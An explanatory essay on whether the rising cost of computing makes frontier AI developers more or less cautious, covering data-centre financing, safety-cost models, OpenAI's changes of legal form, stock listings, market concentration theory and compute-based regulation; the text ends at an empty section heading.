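# How the cost of computing affects which AI developers can afford to be careful

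## What frontier AI costs and what caution adds

A frontier model is an AI system among the most capable of its day. Only a few developers train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and each generation has needed far more computing than the last. Economists measure an industry's capital intensity by how much money a firm must invest per unit of output. In frontier AI, the money goes into chips, data centres and training, and the unit of output is one model.

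Some developers also take on extra costs by testing a model for longer than they need to before selling it, or by delaying training the next one, because they think it might do serious harm. People who study the industry disagree about whether the rising cost of building frontier models makes this caution rarer. Understanding the disagreement requires a rough idea of what the money buys and how much caution adds to the cost.

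### What the money buys

Most of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. A one-gigawatt campus, five times the size, would cost about $41 billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a similar figure in its running collection *The finances of AI*: $38 billion up front, then $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner therefore spends nearly all the money before training the first model, and saves very little by leaving the chips idle for a month.

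AI developers often don't own the computing hardware they use. OpenAI owned no significant amount of it in 2024 and rented from cloud providers instead, according to Epoch AI. Such a developer pays for computing capacity, or "compute", which it uses for research and development and for serving paying customers.

Developing a model takes more computing than the usual talk of "the cost of training a model" suggests. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of that on final runs. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.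 The estimates are very uncertain, but a quoted price for a final run probably leaves out most of what the model cost to develop. A rival that learns from the leader which ideas work could therefore skip much of the exploration and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits this pattern, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so Denain and Wu leave the question open.

Epoch AI's *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies* (February 2026) breaks down companies' total spending. The figures below are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

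| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 (30%) | 134 (43%) | 120 (38%) |

The Anthropic column is the least reliable because it comes from press reports of the company's own projections, while the Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue, MiniMax six times and Z.ai more than eleven times. The absolute numbers have also quickly gone out of date. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

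Training costs at the frontier grow about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated in November). Two other rates in the same collection roughly account for this figure. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has improved about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, so better chips offset only a modest part of the growth in compute.

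On that trend, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 billion in two years, which is roughly how long a gigawatt data centre takes to build. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to arrange capacity for a run about twelve times as expensive as its current one, well before it knows how much the current one will earn.

### Who pays for the data centres

Hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large cloud data centres, do much of the building. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up four companies' own forecasts of their 2026 capital spending, as of October, and gets $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh expects these four and Oracle to spend more than $800 billion, up from just over $400 billion in 2025 and about $97 billion in 2020.

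These totals cover more than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. OpenAI's commitment for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at about $50 billion, is a better guide to what one leading developer has to pay in a year.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 capital spending at the five companies has grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Borrowing fills part of the gap, though how much depends on what one counts. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) reports average quarterly investment of $196 billion and net new debt of $30 billion from late 2024 to mid-2026, so new debt equaled about 15%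 of investment. That figure leaves out future lease and purchase obligations, and it averages over a period when borrowing was rising.

The Bank of England's estimate is much higher. It expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be nearly two-fifths of $800 billion in capital spending. But bond issuance is a gross figure, which can include bonds that replace older debt, and the Bank may group the companies differently. The borrowed share seems to be between 15% and 40%, and rising.

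In the *Financial Stability Report* published on 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". (Financing is circular when, for instance, a supplier funds a customer who then buys from it.) The committee worries that trouble in one part of the system now spreads more easily to others. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, and these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. However, debt at ten large technology companies, including chipmakers, fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, according to research published by the St. Louis Fed, and the hyperscalers do not look close to distress. The developers who rent from them mostly lose money and depend on others to keep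 funding them, so a change of mood among investors would probably affect them early.

### What caution costs

Caution here means giving up money, time or market share to lower the risk of serious harm. Its main forms are testing, safety research, delaying training and withholding release.

In testing, the developer's own staff or outsiders probe a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. This costs money for people and compute. It also delays the release if the developer waits for the results, and a developer in a hurry can save time by testing less or by releasing the model before the tests are finished.

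Safety research, which is work on making models less likely to cause harm, takes money, but much of what a developer gives up for it is the chance to use the same chips for something else. The economist Gan starts from this tradeoff in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with a baseline split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. To double the safety share to 10 percent, the developer could take five points from customers, which would reduce the capacity it sells by a ninth but leave its research schedule unchanged. It could instead take them from capability research, which would preserve its sales but slow its research. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so a cut from 50 to 45 percent slows research by only about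 5 percent at a given point.

Gan mentions a more ambitious proposal, a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If a third of the research compute in Gan's baseline went to those purposes, capability research's share of compute would fall from 50 percent to about 37 percent, and by the same formula its pace would fall by about a seventh. These figures rest on a model's assumptions, and nobody has measured whether the square-root relationship holds at a real developer. But they suggest that safety research can slow capability research by a good deal less than its share of compute implies.

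A developer that delays training mainly loses time. The cost of delay consists of the rent and salaries it pays while waiting, the later arrival of revenue from its next model, and possibly the loss of some of its lead over rivals. Waiting is commercially riskier when a rival is close behind, and Gan's model represents this risk with a deadline that allows no capability to arrive more than 12 months late.

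A developer that withholds a model, or sells it only to a few customers it trusts, mainly loses sales. It has already paid for the model, so its loss is all the revenue it gives up, minus what it saves by not serving customers and what it gains from using the model internally.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) borrows the term "safety tax" from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The tax is the extra cost of a system built to be safe, compared with an equally capable system built without that care. It is narrower than the cost of caution because it compares two systems, and so leaves out the cost of withholding a model. The tax can be zero or negative. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but crashed often. Some safety research also makes models more useful, which offsets part of its cost.

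### When the cost grows with the developer

A safety tax burdens small developers more than large ones only if it grows more slowly than their spending on compute. Consider two hypothetical developers, one spending $1 billion a year on compute and the other $20 billion. If an adequate testing programme costs $100 million whatever the size of the model, it adds 10% to the smaller developer's spending and 0.5% to the larger one's. If safety instead takes compute equal to 5% of each developer's budget, the smaller one pays $50 million and the larger one $1 billion, but the burden is proportionally the same.

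When developers' budgets grow with the cost of frontier AI, a fixed safety cost takes up a smaller share of them, while a proportional cost takes up the same share. If both budgets rise 3.5-fold in a year, the $100 million programme falls to about 2.9% of the smaller budget and 0.14% of the larger. A fixed cost therefore becomes easier to bear for any developer that can keep up, though it remains hardest on the smallest.

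Jensen and colleagues' model allows for both cases, and for a worse one. It defines a system's performance as p = B·P^β and its safety as s = A·S^α / p^θ, where P and S are the compute used for performance and for safety. The exponents α and β describe how effectively compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. To keep s constant as P grows, a developer has to raise S in proportion to P^(βθ/α). If θ is zero, the compute needed for safety stays fixed. If θ equals α/β, it grows in proportion to the compute used for performance, and if θ is higher, it grows faster. For example, if α and β are both one half and θ is 2, using ten times the compute for performance requires a hundred times the compute for safety.

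Jensen and colleagues point out that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. Whether the cost of caution is fixed or grows with a developer's computing probably depends on the form of caution. Designing a set of tests looks mostly like a fixed cost, though running them costs more for a more expensive model. If a safety team receives a set share of the chips, its cost grows in proportion to the developer's computing. A month's delay costs more the more capacity the developer has rented, and withholding a release costs more the more the model would have sold. Large developers therefore have the clearest advantage in testing, and may have none when caution means delaying or withholding a release.

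### Selection and pressure

Rising costs could change how careful the industry is in two ways. They could affect which developers get funded and survive (the selection effect) and how a given developer behaves as its bills grow (the pressure effect). Either effect could make the industry more or less careful.

In a hypothetical group of ten developers, five test each model for eight weeks and five for two, an average of five weeks. If costs rise and four of the careful developers fail to raise money, the average among the six survivors drops to three weeks through selection, although none of them has changed its habits. If costs rise and all ten survive, but the careful five cut their testing to four weeks, the average also drops to three, this time through pressure. The average alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

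Researchers could look for selection by recording how careful developers were before they sought funding, then checking which ones got it and which stayed at the frontier. They could look for pressure by following a single developer through a large rise in its costs or commitments and checking whether it tested less, spent less on safety research or weakened its published promises. Those changes could have other causes, since models become more capable, rivals catch up and laws change over the same years, so it helps to compare the developer with another whose costs did not rise. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when new investors replace a company's leadership and different people make the decisions at the same company.

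If selection is the main reason caution is lost, funding a careful developer increases caution. If pressure is the main reason, the same funding may come with the compute bill that makes the developer less careful.

There are three competing views on how rising costs affect caution among AI developers overall. The first is that rising costs favour less careful developers, because careful ones spend money and time on caution that their rivals spend on getting ahead. The second is that fewer developers can afford to race, and those that remain are more careful because they have more to lose from a disaster. The third is that costs alone make little difference to who is careful, because a careful company can attract the capital it needs.

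## The case that rising costs favour less cautious builders

The view that rising costs make the industry less careful rests on four premises:

1. Building frontier models takes more money than donors or patient founders can supply.
2. The outside investors who supply the rest expect growth.
3. Caution lowers their return, or delays it.
4. Careful developers therefore either fail to raise the money or become less careful once they have it.

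The first premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion for annual training runs, and the first run costs $100 million. If the cost then rises 3.5-fold a year, the rate at the frontier, the gift covers two runs but not a third. A gift of $10 billion covers four. The premise fits Google and Meta less well, because they can pay for much of their AI work with money from their other businesses.

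The second premise doesn't require investors to be unusually greedy. Venture capitalists spread their money over many companies, hoping that one or two enormous successes will pay for the rest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that this gives them a reason to encourage risky strategies. As for the third premise, an investor who wants a 30% annual return will value the same sale about 12% lower if it comes six months later. Caution could still pay for itself by preventing an expensive accident or winning customers, and much of the disagreement about rising costs is about how often it does.

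The selection effect requires the first three premises, and also that investors have a less careful developer to fund instead and can tell the two apart. If caution slows a developer down, its sales will be lower when it next asks for money, so investors can pick out the less careful one by backing whoever is growing faster, without studying anyone's safety policy.

The pressure effect can work on a developer that has no rivals. It requires investors, or others with a stake, to keep some influence over the developer after they have paid, such as through votes, contract conditions or the developer's need for more money. Rising costs strengthen the last of these, because a given sum runs out sooner. The third premise doesn't have to be true for this effect, because managers who believe that investors will punish a delay may cut testing to avoid one.

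The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe one way this happens, which they call amoral drift. A bidder offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by dropping a costly scruple. Each small shareholder may dislike the idea but sells, knowing that one vote won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the scruple themselves.

Private AI companies have few dispersed shareholders, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the pressure for profit to staff and suppliers instead. A young company short of cash pays its researchers partly in shares, and may pay its cloud provider the same way. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, profit when the company's value rises, and they have far more leverage than ordinary shareholders because the company can't operate without them. If this is right, more expensive computing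 adds to the problem, because the developer's survival depends more on a supplier it can pay only in equity.

### OpenAI's changes of legal form

OpenAI is the best example for this view because it started with almost the opposite incentives and published its reasons each time it changed them. It began as a nonprofit in December 2015, and its founders wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Funders had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

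Emails published in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) show that the founders had also planned for caution. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, told his co-founder Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Most of the $1 billion never arrived. Donors gave $137 million in cash, along with cloud credits and discounts, according to OpenAI's *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (2024). In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wanted to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000. He thought the hardware would cost at most $12 million, and running it for a year another $5–6 million. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous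 system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, might take less than $10 billion of hardware.

In January 2018 another co-founder, Greg Brockman, reported that in talks with possible backers he had found "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments" from the same people. This is very direct evidence for the first premise. In December Musk, who had by then left the board, wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

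In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever explained in *OpenAI LP* (2019) that OpenAI had to invest billions in computing and staff, and that they knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much while serving its mission. OpenAI gave up its freedom from investors, but the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

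OpenAI also said that it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Brockman explained in *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI* (2019) that a product was the most obvious way to cover costs but "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license some of its technology instead. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything and wouldn't do so against its mission. But that October, Vanian (2019) called the $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need, in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*. According to OpenAI, by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more capital, so it built its first product.

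This is the clearest example of financial pressure in OpenAI's history, because the company gives fundraising as the reason. It is less clear whether it made OpenAI less careful. A product brings customers and deadlines, but OpenAI says building one taught it how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the lab.

By late 2023 Microsoft had invested another $10 billion, and the nonprofit's board still had full legal control. That November the board fired Altman. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured all OpenAI staff of jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. One former director said the board had fired him to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

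OpenAI's legal documents did not change in the crisis, but the board had lost the practical power to remove a chief executive whom the staff and Microsoft wanted to keep. Both had money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of a deal to buy employees' shares and considered valuing their holdings at zero. After Altman returned, a sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also supplied the computing, and Altman had once said that losing its servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". The chapter offers this explanation for the board's defeat as speculation, and staff may instead have thought that the board was wrong.

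Investors who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if the company didn't reorganise within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). That December OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI said that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at this scale.

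This plan would have given up more than any earlier one. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, sets out the losses. OpenAI would no longer have a duty, enforceable by state attorneys general, to put its charitable purpose ahead of profit, and the nonprofit would by default no longer own any AGI that OpenAI built. The signatories also asked what would happen to an unusually direct commitment to caution in OpenAI's charter, the promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

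In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but still drop the profit cap. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. OpenAI completed the change in October. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

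The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with 26% of the company, Microsoft with about 27%, and staff and other investors with the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the company's directors, can replace them at any time, and has a committee that oversees safety.

The Foundation mainly gave up its claim to everything above the investors' cap. In exchange, it got its shares and the right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the trade so bad that he titled his account *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Fortune (2025) noted that the change could also give shareholders more say. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who must check the company must also weigh its shareholders' interests.

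Since then OpenAI has had ordinary shares, the kind that companies sell on a stock exchange. It filed preliminary papers to list in June 2026, but Altman said in September that it had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In November he described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said that the times called for more caution. Despite the delay, the company still needs outside money to pay its computing bill of about $50 billion for the year.

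### What a stock market listing might change

In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, published in early 2026, the venture investor Michael Dempsey argued that people who care about safety had about a year to build it into AI companies before stock market listings and competition made that impossible. He thought fast-moving developers had already won the market, and that the main check left on them was their researchers, who could threaten to quit. He expected safety researchers to lose that leverage within 12 to 18 months as AI took over more of their work.

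After the company went public, hundreds of thousands of investors would be pricing its shares every second. The growth they were paying for would come from uses such as autonomous agents, where safety review is slowest and most likely to delay a launch. Dempsey saw developers' weakened pledges to pause as a sign that the old constraints were already disappearing.

Dempsey proposes making safety profitable by writing it into the certification of AI products for businesses, into service contracts and into liability for what autonomous systems do. If that worked, caution would raise returns and the third premise would fail. He also allows that Google may be an exception, because a serious accident there could lead to an antitrust breakup. Google has had public shareholders since 2004, so even by his account going public doesn't always lead a company to sacrifice safety.

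Anthropic did list within his window, on 19 November 2026. A few days earlier, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, had put the worry more cautiously. She told the Associated Press that the "real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their models' guardrails as they faced more competition, including from Chinese models that refuse less. If she is right, a company's good conduct while safety costs little is weak evidence against the third premise.

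In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes a more specific test, which is whether the people with authority to pause a release would still have that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price falls, which gives investors a reason to pressure the company.

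Developers may also adapt before anyone presses them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's filing for investors as downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety. This is one critic's reading, and Anthropic may still intend to pay costs that the filing plays down. A stock market listing could also encourage caution. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that public companies have to answer many more questions, and that this openness could be as powerful a check as Anthropic's special governance.

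### OpenAI's defence

In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), Altman, Brockman and three other co-founders recall realising in 2017 that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They believed they could serve OpenAI's mission only by building AGI themselves or staying close to those who did. If they were right about the money, an OpenAI that refused investors would have fallen behind and left the frontier to others. That would also have reduced caution at the frontier, by removing a developer careful enough to turn investors down.

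The company also argues that its commercial success pays for its mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, and that it would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. The shares are worth more than 900 times what donors gave in cash. But charitable spending doesn't make the company more careful, and the Foundation, which oversees the company, could be less willing to slow it down because it owns so much of it. If withholding a model cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion. Its financial interest was more distant under the profit cap, because investors had to reach their maximum return first.

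A better argument is that the nonprofit kept control. Before the change took effect, OpenAI promised that the new company's charter and governance would require its mission to guide safety decisions. The Foundation can enforce this by replacing directors if it is willing to act against the wishes of staff and large shareholders, but OpenAI's board failed when it defied them in 2023.

### Capital, ambition and changed beliefs

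Even if OpenAI became less careful as it raised money, the money may not have been the cause. The founders were tempted by profit before any investor had a claim on them. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions. Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before the founders knew what computing would cost.

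In private notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman ranked three options. He most wanted a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, then a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and last to quit and start something else. He put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that more money wouldn't make it move faster at that point, so he preferred a for-profit before OpenAI strictly needed one. Ambition may explain that preference, but he and his colleagues also expected to need about $10 billion eventually and doubted that a nonprofit could raise it. The cost of computing therefore made a nonprofit look unlikely to last.

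Beliefs about who should have AI also changed. In a letter to staff published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025), Altman recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought only a few trusted people should have it. He now wanted to put powerful tools in everyone's hands, and trusted that the good would far outweigh the bad. He wrote that the profit cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors. He also mentioned needing hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. A developer that sincerely comes to think wide release is good will withhold less, whoever funds it. But it may also come to that belief more easily when its funding depends on sales, and we can't tell from the letters and emails which came first. OpenAI also published many of these documents during a legal fight with Musk,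 and its side benefits from an account in which everyone agreed that the mission needed capital.

The terms of the later funding rounds are better evidence, because they tie a particular change to a particular sum. The investors' right to reclaim $6.6 billion and SoftBank's condition on $22.5 billion both gave OpenAI strong reasons to reorganise. But investors did not require an end to the nonprofit's control of the business, which OpenAI had planned in December 2024. Two attorneys general took an interest in the plan, the nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank still approved the money.

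## The case that high costs leave fewer and more careful builders

The attorneys general who questioned OpenAI's restructuring dealt with one large, well-known company. They might have faced thousands of developers, many of them anonymous or abroad, if anyone could build a frontier model for $100,000. People who think rising costs make AI safer start from this contrast. They argue that high costs keep out most of those who might build a dangerous model, and that the few who remain have more time, money and reason to be careful.

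High costs could make the world much safer by keeping builders out, even if those who remain are fairly careless. If 1,000 organisations could afford to build a dangerous model, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of recklessly releasing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. With five builders it would be 0.5%, or about 5% if each were ten times as reckless.

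The other arguments are about how the remaining developers behave. A rival that needs two years and tens of billions of dollars to build a data centre can't overtake the leader during an extra three months of testing. A developer with few competitors may be able to charge well above its costs and spend some of the difference on safety research. It also has more to lose from a disaster, since a well-known company with $40 billion of data centres can't close and reopen under another name. And a government can inspect five companies much more thoroughly than 1,000.

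### Why a bigger market may not bring more builders

This argument depends on the number of builders staying small, which high costs alone don't guarantee. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that as frontier models get more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market for AI is also growing, and they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

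In *Sunk costs and market structure*, the economist John Sutton (1991) offered a reason why some industries stay concentrated however large their markets become. In many industries, the cost of entry is roughly fixed, such as the price of an efficient factory. As the market grows, more firms can cover that cost, and each firm's share can shrink towards zero. In other industries, firms win customers by spending more up front on research, advertising or better equipment. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, endogenous because the firms' own rivalry determines how much they spend and sunk because they can't get the money back. As such a market grows, firms have more to gain from winning customers, so they spend more to do it, and the cost of competing rises with the market.

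Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, sets out the formal result for firms that first choose how much to spend up front, then compete on price in a market of size S. If a firm that spends K times as much as any rival can always earn at least a fraction δ of S, before subtracting what it spent, then the largest firm's market share can't fall below a certain level, however large the market becomes.

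To see why, let F be the amount the biggest spender spends. A newcomer could spend KF and earn at least δS, so somebody will enter unless KF is at least δS. F must therefore be at least δS/K. The biggest spender has to recover F from its sales, so its sales must also be at least δS/K, and its share of the market at least δ/K.

For example, suppose a firm spending three times as much as any rival would earn at least half of a $60 billion market. The biggest spender must then spend at least $10 billion, and needs at least a sixth of all sales to recover it. If the market doubles to $120 billion, the minimum spending doubles to $20 billion, but the minimum share is still a sixth.

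Ellickson tested the theory on American food shops. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores with more products, while small groceries compete mostly on location. In larger and larger local markets, the share of the four biggest supermarket firms levelled off above 30%, while that of the four biggest grocery firms fell below 10%. In a later paper, *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, he found that between four and six firms took most of the sales in each of 51 regional markets, whatever its size.

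AI seems to fit this pattern. A developer that spends more on training usually gets a better model, which it can sell to millions of customers. Korinek and Vipra don't apply Sutton's theorem, but they describe a similar pressure and suggest that it contributed to the deals three young companies made with larger ones in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI.

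However, the same theory gives reason to doubt that the survivors will have money to spare. It predicts few firms because each spends heavily to beat the others, and that spending uses up the profits that might have paid for caution. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that AI developers have to put every dollar back into the next training run, because rivals catch up with any developer that slows down. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show expenses of about twice revenue, which fits this kind of competition better than it fits an oligopoly with comfortable profits.

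### How many builders there are

Far more developers can match last year's best AI models than can match this year's. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. But Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI (now SpaceXAI) at the frontier.

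In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power.

| Developer | Central estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
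| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, so the amount a newcomer needs to reach the frontier is rising quickly. But no developer is far ahead of the rest. By the central estimates, OpenAI had less than three times as much computing as SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI isn't sure that OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind.

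Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, out of more than 15 million in the world, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Much of the remaining three-fifths belongs to companies that could train frontier models themselves or rent the capacity to someone who wants to. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. xAI is a recent example of a rich newcomer. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-rated models.

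A developer's share of computing is also weak evidence of whether it can afford to slow down. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that an industry can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers, not because competition is weak.

### Computing as a point of regulation

The argument that a few large builders are easier to watch has better support. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) explain why governments might regulate AI through its hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Inspectors can count the chips and work out how many operations they can perform. Suppliers can refuse to sell or rent them, whereas nobody can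 take back a published algorithm. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, an important type.

Epoch AI's figures show roughly how much outsiders can learn about a developer's computing capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. From this, Epoch AI can estimate OpenAI's capacity to within about 30%. Google DeepMind's capacity is harder to estimate because it shares its parent company's chips with other users, and the top of Epoch AI's range is two and a half times the bottom.

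A building's power supply also doesn't show what its chips are doing. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and the other half to serve customers. A regulator would need records from the developer or its cloud provider to tell a dangerous training run from a busy day of customer requests.

Three American states have laws whose requirements depend on the size of the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must all report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

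New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

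The revenue threshold matters because a law based on operations alone would cover more small companies every year. Training with 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, and better chips lower that price by about a third a year.

Complying with these laws probably costs far less than training a model. A developer that employed 20 people on compliance at $500,000 each and paid auditors $5 million would spend $15 million a year. That would be 3% of revenue for a company just over the threshold, and about a tenth of the cost of one 10^26-operation run. For OpenAI, it would be 0.03% of this year's computing bill. On these assumptions, the laws would hardly affect which developers can stay at the frontier.

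The fines are small too. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so it has little financial reason to fear a first fine. California also lets each developer write its own framework, so a careless company can comply by writing a weak one and following it. But with so few companies to watch, journalists and regulators can read every framework closely and notice when one gets weaker.

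### Cheaper capabilities and fast followers

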